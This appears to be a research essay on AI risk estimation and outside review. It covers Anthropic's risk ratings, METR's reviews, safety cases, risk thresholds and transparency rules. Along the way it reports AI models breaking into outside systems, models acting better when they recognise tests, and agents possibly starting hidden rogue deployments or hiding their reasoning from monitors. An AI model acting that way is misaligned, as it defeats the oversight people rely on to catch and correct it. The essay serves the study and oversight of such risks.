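The breakdown is still useful because it lets a critic accept the rating for pervasive misalignment and reject the one for safeguards, which a single overall verdict would not allow. A rough numerical range beside each verbal rating would keep that advantage and let readers check the arithmetic. Anthropic's staff might find it hard to agree on the ranges, but if one person's "low" is ten times another's, the company would benefit from finding out.

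### From "very low" to "low"

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic rated it "very low" again in February 2026, and "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April, after building the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. In August, the company raised the rating to "low".

According to Anthropic, the argument had hardly changed. TNW quotes the company as saying that its claims "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and reports that it raised the rating because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Some senior staff opposed the change. An instance of Claude that reviewed the draft with access to internal documents wrote that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company".

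Developers can reasonably raise a risk estimate while keeping the argument for a lower one. Suppose the argument implies a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall estimate is then 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 0.06%, six times what the argument implies. If an incident raises the chance that the argument is wrong from 5% to 10%, the overall estimate rises to about 0.11%, even though the argument is unchanged.

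Anthropic's case relies on noticing when models misbehave, but it didn't notice that its models had broken into outside systems until a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. Thezvi raises this as an objection and would be inclined to rate the risk "medium".

Thezvi also found a simpler problem. Anthropic rates the overall risk as "very low", but it rates one part of that risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts. The mistake would have been easy to see with numbers, because 0.5% plus 0.01% can't equal 0.01%.

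### Biological weapons: more numbers, less structure

The section on chemical and biological weapons has no comparable formula, but unlike the misalignment section, it gives probabilities. For new kinds of biological weapons, thezvi reports a 1–10% chance that each potential attacker tries to develop one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that a successful developer releases the weapon, on purpose or by accident.

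Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 for each attacker, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. The overall estimates that thezvi cites run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten potential attackers. Anthropic thinks 1 in 50 is on the high side.

Anthropic estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thinks a new weapon could do at least ten times as much harm as the pandemic. If the first figure is $200 billion, one COVID-sized event costs $20 trillion and the weapon $200 trillion. The expected loss is then between $1 billion and $400 billion a year. Anthropic rates the biological risk "low, but not negligible", according to thezvi's summary, but a reader might well not consider an expected loss of $400 billion a year low.

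Because the ranges are explicit, critics can say exactly what they reject. Thezvi thinks the estimated chance of release is far too low given the history of laboratory accidents, and argues that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. The second point matters most for judging the developer, because without a baseline nobody can tell how much of the 1 in 50 would exist without Anthropic's models.

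Anthropic later had to correct a rating in this section. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological misuse didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic found the gap, it had an AI model search the exchanges. The model flagged 1,197, most of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

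The February report had rated this risk "very low" without considering those platforms. Anthropic has since changed the rating to "low", partly because finding one such gap makes it more likely that there are others. A developer can estimate how often a filter fails under attack, but that failure rate doesn't apply when the filter is switched off. A realistic estimate would also need to include the chance of such mistakes, based on how often the company has found them before.

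### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold would limit the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes one possible threshold, under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

Proponents of setting risk limits in advance argue that these limits would bring companies' decisions closer to what society is willing to accept and help companies spend their safety budgets consistently. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company with a product to sell to decide that whatever risk it finds is tolerable. Developers remain free to choose their safeguards, so nobody has to prescribe one that may soon be out of date.

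The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A threshold may also make the estimates worse, because a company that can't release a model with an estimated risk above 1% has a reason to arrive at 0.9%. Setting a threshold also requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, which safeguards are worth their cost, and how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds, and treating them as only one input to decisions. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

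The earlier formula for misuse illustrates how this could work. Suppose 50 people a year would attempt an attack, 2% of them would succeed without AI, and half would get past the AI's safeguards. AI then adds 0.5 × (u − 1) successful attacks a year, where u is the factor by which it multiplies an attacker's chance of success. If society accepts at most 0.1 extra attacks a year, u can be no higher than 1.2. If better safeguards let only 5% of attackers through, u can be as high as 3. This gives the developer a capability threshold for each level of safeguards and a reason for it. The inputs are still guesses, but outsiders can dispute them separately from the question of how many attacks are acceptable.

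A numerical risk limit needs evidence to support it, such as the accident record used in aviation. American regulators based their limit for each catastrophic failure, one in a billion per flight hour, on past accident rates. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They divided that rate among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures to get one in a billion for each.

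No manufacturer could confirm such a rate by test flights, which would have to run for about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead estimate it from the measured failure rates of parts, using designs in which several independent parts must fail together to cause an accident. AI developers lack both an accident record from which to derive a limit and the components with known failure rates that they would need to show that they meet it.

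British nuclear regulators use two limits for the yearly risk of death to a member of the public. They treat a risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Two limits might suit AI better than one, because an uncertain estimate will often fall between them. A regulator could then ask for more safeguards or better evidence without having to decide whether the model is safe.

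### Acceptance criteria and the safety margin in the EU Code

Measure 4.1 of the EU Code requires signatories to explain how they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. For the main risks, they must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to risk estimates, so a company can comply without stating how much harm it would accept. However, it must justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, which is difficult to do well without some estimate of the harm.

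Signatories must also leave a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that understate what the model can do, and safeguards that attackers get around. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

Suppose a developer will not release a model that can complete 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its new model completes 14%. The testers think they may have missed a quarter of the model's true ability, which would put it at 18.7%. Better tools over the next six months might raise that by a fifth, to 22.4%. The model therefore passes on its measured score but fails once the developer adds a margin for both corrections. A second developer could assume smaller corrections and release the same model, so a regulator should ask for the reasoning behind the margin as well as the result.

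### Safety cases and confidence figures

Anthropic's misalignment argument resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made operators of offshore oil and gas platforms write safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to argue that the platform is safe enough, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* applies the term to Bowman and colleagues' 2025 work.

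A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model cannot give amateur criminals significant help with cyberattacks". The developer splits it into smaller claims: the tests cover the skills that matter, the testers brought out the model's full ability, and the scores are below the level at which the model would be useful. Each smaller claim needs evidence. Reviewers look for anything that would defeat the claim, such as a better tool that doubles the model's score.

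Some researchers attach probabilities to these claims. If a reviewer is 95% confident in the first and 90% confident in each of the other two, and the doubts are unrelated, the confidence that all three hold is 77%. The remaining 23% is the chance that at least one claim fails, not the chance of disaster. If one does fail, the model might be slightly useful to criminals or very useful, so the developer still has to estimate how much harm would follow to work out the risk.

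When one claim supports all the others in a case, doubt about that claim limits confidence in the whole case. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a model lacks covert capabilities, and would be 99% confident in the rest of the case if that is right but only 50% confident if it is wrong. The reviewer's overall confidence is then about 94%. Perfect evidence for everything else, assuming the model lacks covert capabilities, would raise it only to 95%, so the developer should focus on testing for covert capabilities.

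Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety case in 2017 and showed that they can produce implausible results. In 2025, Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. They found the numbers hard to produce, but found that trying to produce them improved the case, because a reviewer who has to choose between 80% and 95% must first work out what could make the claim false.

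## What evidence does an outside reviewer need to judge a developer's estimate?

External reviewers are people or organizations outside the developer who judge its risk estimate. They need to see the evidence behind a claim in a safety case before they can assign it a probability, such as 80% or 95%. Most of that evidence belongs to the developer, which has an interest in the answer, so reviewers need to know what to ask for and what kind of mistake each document could reveal.

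### Nine requests and the errors they expose

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that tidies up clients' databases. The company estimates that the agent will cause one serious data loss a year, which is below its limit of three. Its risk model multiplies 10 million tasks a year by a 1-in-100,000 chance that the agent deletes the wrong files and a 1% chance that the client has no usable backup. A reviewer makes nine requests:

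| Request | Error it can expose | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and definitions | Uses or harms left out | The company's own staff run another 5 million tasks a year |
| Risk model, with ranges and sources | A guess that looks like a measurement | The 1% is the median of ten staff guesses, from 0.5% to 4% |
| Raw results and random samples | Miscounts and careless grading | The logs match the company's count |
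| How the company chose its experts, and where they disagreed | Agreement that depends on who took part | The 4% came from the only person who restores backups |
| Sensitivity to each assumption | A conclusion that hangs on one weak number | Nobody had calculated it |
| Detection limits | Failures that the tests can't see | The monitor caught 10 of 20 deletions planted as a check |
| Contrary evidence | Selective reporting | An engineer's memo describes a week without backups |
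| Past forecasts with outcomes | Habitual optimism | Last year's forecast was one loss, and there were six |
| Statement of what the company withheld | A conclusion that rests on hidden evidence | The public version omits the memo |

With the staff's tasks included, there are 15 million tasks a year. If the monitor misses half of the wrong deletions, the true rate is 1 in 50,000, or 300 a year. If 1% of those have no backup, the agent causes three serious losses a year, which is exactly the company's limit. The staff's range of 0.5% to 4% gives 1.5 to 12 losses. The company's estimate of one is below that range, even though nobody lied and the raw count was correct.

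The monitor's detection rate is uncertain because it comes from only 20 planted cases. The true rate could be from about 27% to 73%, so the number of wrong deletions could be between roughly 200 and 550. To calculate these ranges, a reviewer needs the number of planted cases as well as the rate.

A reviewer can use a sensitivity calculation to decide what to check next. In the company's original model, the share of clients without backups would have had to triple before the estimate reached the limit. After the corrections, any increase in that share puts the estimate over the limit. The reviewer should therefore spend the remaining time on backups and talk to the person who gave the 4% figure.

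Past forecasts are probably the easiest evidence to check. If the true average had been one loss a year, as forecast, six or more would occur in only about one year in 1,700. One bad year is a single observation, and all six losses might have come from the week without backups. But the forecast didn't allow for such a week, which is useful to know when judging the people who made it.

Evidence against the estimate is the hardest to request, because the reviewer doesn't know what exists. Specific written questions help, because they are harder to sidestep. "Has any employee objected to this estimate?" is harder to avoid than "Is there anything else we should know?", and a false answer to it would be a clear breach of trust.

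### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. It accepted the overall conclusion in each review below, but its opinion of the supporting argument varied a lot.

| Review | Subject | Evidence METR saw | View of the conclusion | View of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, an internal critique, interviews | Agreed | Mostly adequate |
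| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Full report and other internal material | Agreed | Several weak subclaims |
| May 2026 | Automated research by models up to Opus 4.6 | Report and other internal material | Agreed, thanks to later evidence | Inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in the models of July 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate |
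| November 2026 | Automated research by the models of July 2026 | Internal report, extensive data, interviews | Agreed that risk was low | A warning threshold may already have been crossed |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) comes closest to covering the list above. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critical draft by its own stress-testing team and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also used an "assurance checklist" to ask the company to confirm assumptions that the report's argument depended on. It then asked how Anthropic had checked its monitors, what had happened with a deceptive persona in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. The public can see the checklist but not Anthropic's answers.

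METR rated 16 claims separately, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the other two. It objected mainly to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The tests would miss a model that acted on a bad goal "instinctively", without writing anything down. METR thought this was unlikely, and that the model was too limited for it to matter much. METR also rejected Anthropic's use of the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks as evidence of limited ability, because a very capable model can still be easy to trick.

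METR also asked Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out to be wrong.

In its March 2026 review, METR thought that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had by then been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it comes only after release, so Anthropic couldn't have used it when deciding whether to release the model.

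METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows why a reviewer needs raw results. Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR found that the summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

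The size of a survey sample matters more than a miscount of one respondent. Suppose a company asks five employees whether a model could replace a researcher, and none says yes. The true share of staff who would say yes could still be as high as 45%. If one of the five never answered, the limit rises to 53%. Either result is weak evidence about the model, and a reviewer who sees only the summary "no respondents said yes" can't tell whether four or five people answered.

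METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

### How a reviewer can accept the conclusion and reject the argument

A reviewer can agree with a developer's estimate and still find the evidence for it inadequate. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's case that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the company was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from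 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

This can look like a quibble, since both sides arrive at a low risk. An invented example shows why it isn't:

| | Developer's argument | Reviewer's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Model is capable of causing a catastrophe | 60% | 2% |
| Model is misaligned, if capable | 1% | 30% |
| Safeguards fail, if both are true | 50% | 50% |
| Risk now | 0.3% | 0.3% |
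| Risk once a model is certainly capable | 0.5% | 15% |

The developer and the reviewer would both approve today's model. A year later, the developer would also approve a more capable model, but the reviewer would be alarmed. A low risk rating based on a model's limited ability stops being valid as models improve, so readers need to know which argument supports the rating.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Whether the methods would do so is worth asking about any risk assessment. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% probability that a model is dangerously misaligned, and knows that a safe model would pass the company's tests 90% of the time. A pass lowers that probability only to about 14% if a misaligned model would pass 60% of the time, but to under 3% if it would pass 10% of the time. Developers can estimate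 how often a misaligned model would pass by deliberately training such models and testing them, though a model that becomes misaligned by accident may be harder to catch.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the risk report. Even so, that version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers were therefore missing evidence of weaker monitoring, which is worse than missing information that favors neither conclusion.

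### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's access in November was much deeper. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, headcounts, AI usage and the computing power used in training, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

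METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Using benchmarks alone, it estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The confidence interval alone would have made the estimate look more certain than it was, because the interval didn't account for the choice of method. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain.

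The deeper access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and internal statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

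A doubling of the pace was one way to cross Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so the uncertainty around the central estimate mattered. "Not yet 2" describes that estimate accurately, but "1.97, give or take" also lets readers see that nobody could be sure whether the pace had doubled. This uncertainty helps explain why METR could agree that catastrophic risk was low and still find it plausible that the threshold had been crossed.

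### The four-company pilot

A reviewer who examines only one company can't tell whether its problems are unusual. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored those models.

METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

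The companies had no right to approve the published report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have silently withdrawn at any point before it approved the release of its private information. METR also objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor important to its conclusions.

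If companies can drop out of a set of reviews without public notice, the published results can mislead readers even if every word is true. Suppose ten companies take part and four have serious problems. If three of those four leave, readers see seven companies, of which one (14%) has serious problems, instead of four out of ten (40%). Publishing a list of every company that started would fix most of this without revealing any secrets.

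### What a developer can reasonably withhold

Some secrecy is justified. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Few people would want a developer to publish a list of the questions its weapons filters fail to block.

In its 2025 review of Anthropic's report, METR judged the redactions by their scope, whether the stated reasons held up, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had removed technical details about how it filtered data and trained its models, and had marked every gap, which METR thought reasonable. The only missing details that affected METR's judgement concerned how much Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier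 models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a statement that it had given METR this information. For the March 2026 review, METR received five passages that the public version left out.

METR could publish its main conclusions from the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR published a table describing the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them because the material was commercially sensitive.

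The company's argument for withholding evidence is strongest when the evidence explains in detail why research has become faster, because a competitor could use that explanation to speed up its own research within weeks. The argument is weaker for evidence about monitoring or alignment, where copying would mostly do good.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early for outsiders to audit or verify AI companies' claims about losing control of their models. An auditor can check a precise claim against an agreed standard, but these claims are too vague and there is no agreed standard. At this stage, outsiders can more usefully produce evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, gives three reasons for publishing. Companies would learn which safety methods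 work for their rivals, which they can't easily tell each other in private. Scientists with no stake in the AI race could help set standards. Readers could also tell a good evaluator from a lenient one.

The last point seems to me hard to answer from the company's side, so it deserves a direct test.

Two evaluators could each publish the sentence "we examined internal data and agree that the risk is low", even if one spent eleven weeks on the data and the other spent an afternoon. If the company redacts the data from both reports, a reader can tell them apart only by the evaluators' reputations.

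Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible, and notes that METR's Hugging Face report left out the prompts and code behind its analysis. A company could still help reviewers by publishing a rounded figure instead of an exact one, or by releasing redacted evidence after a delay. Training details lose much of their commercial value once newer models replace the ones they describe, but by then the evidence is also less useful for stopping a dangerous release.

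In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside organization, access similar to that of its own risk staff, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't block METR's publications and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

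These terms are a clear improvement on the October review, which Anthropic had the right to veto. They bring the reviewers' access to information closer to the company's, but everyone else still has much less access than the reviewers. Access alone isn't enough for the reviewers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites the view of Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

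### Independence, payment and vetoes

A reviewer's independence matters more the more the public has to rely on the reviewer's judgement. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the November assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

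*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. People also move between the two organisations. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes leaving Anthropic to join METR. Someone who built a developer's safety tests knows where they are weak, but may also find it awkward to criticise former colleagues.

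In its published reviews, METR has twice called Anthropic's case inadequate, which is some evidence against capture. The reviews can't rule capture out, though, because any bias would be easier to find in what METR chose not to pursue. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Gyges's other objections, that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, are harder to answer. Anthropic's search for break-ins flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. If two and a half people each read 200 transcripts every working day for eleven weeks, they would get through 27,500, or 0.3% of them. A team of this size has to rely on sampling and on AI tools, often the company's own. During the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR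 had reached any conclusion. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but banks don't have the power to cancel part of an examination.

A developer's power to veto a review also limits what readers can conclude, even when the developer doesn't use it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions to their October review and that none of their conclusions changed before publication. That is reassuring about this review, but readers can't tell how many others, if any, were never published.

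### What the law and the EU Code guarantee

Legal duties can secure some of the evidence without relying on the developer's goodwill. Under Measure 3.5 of the EU Code, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. This access includes the models' written reasoning and, where appropriate, versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as a policy on disclosing weaknesses responsibly.

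Developers must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Measure 7.2 requires them to justify why the risk is acceptable and to name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to the sensitivity analysis that METR asked for in 2025. Under Measure 7.3, the report must include the risk estimates, the assumptions about how people will use the model, and all relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test. Measure 7.4 requires developers to include any available reports from outside evaluators, within the limits of confidentiality, or explain why they had none.

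Five samples show what a test looks like, but they are too few to check the grading. If graders wrongly marked 10% of the answers, five random samples would include at least one mistake only 41% of the time, while fifty would include one more than 99% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should for any test that decides whether a model is released.

These reports go to the regulator, which avoids part of the confidentiality dispute because the AI Office can examine commercially sensitive evidence without handing it to competitors. The public still has to trust whoever reviews the evidence, but a regulator has powers that an invited reviewer lacks.

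California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as secrecy and security allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why.

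A summary can satisfy SB 53 and still leave out most of the nine items. The law doesn't require raw results, a sensitivity analysis or an outside evaluator. But if a harm occurs in 2029, the law's retention rule could let investigators compare it with what the developer privately expected in 2026. Neither the Code nor SB 53 explicitly requires developers to score their old forecasts, although doing so would take little effort and would show whose estimates deserve more trust.

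### Do developers act on what reviewers find?

METR's reviews contain some signs that outside review leads a developer to improve its reports. An earlier draft of METR's October 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had addressed some of them. Anthropic also prepared changes to its reports after the reviews of March and May 2026. METR reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. It recommends reading its review of the February version, which shows what Anthropic considered good enough before an outsider objected.

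Preparing for a review can help too, as when Anthropic came across its fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR.

Most of these changes were to documents, though, and correcting a report is easier than delaying a product. Outsiders also have difficulty confirming that a company has fixed a technical problem. After METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for gaps in how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its live systems. According to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified this. A reviewer therefore needs the right to repeat the same tests later.
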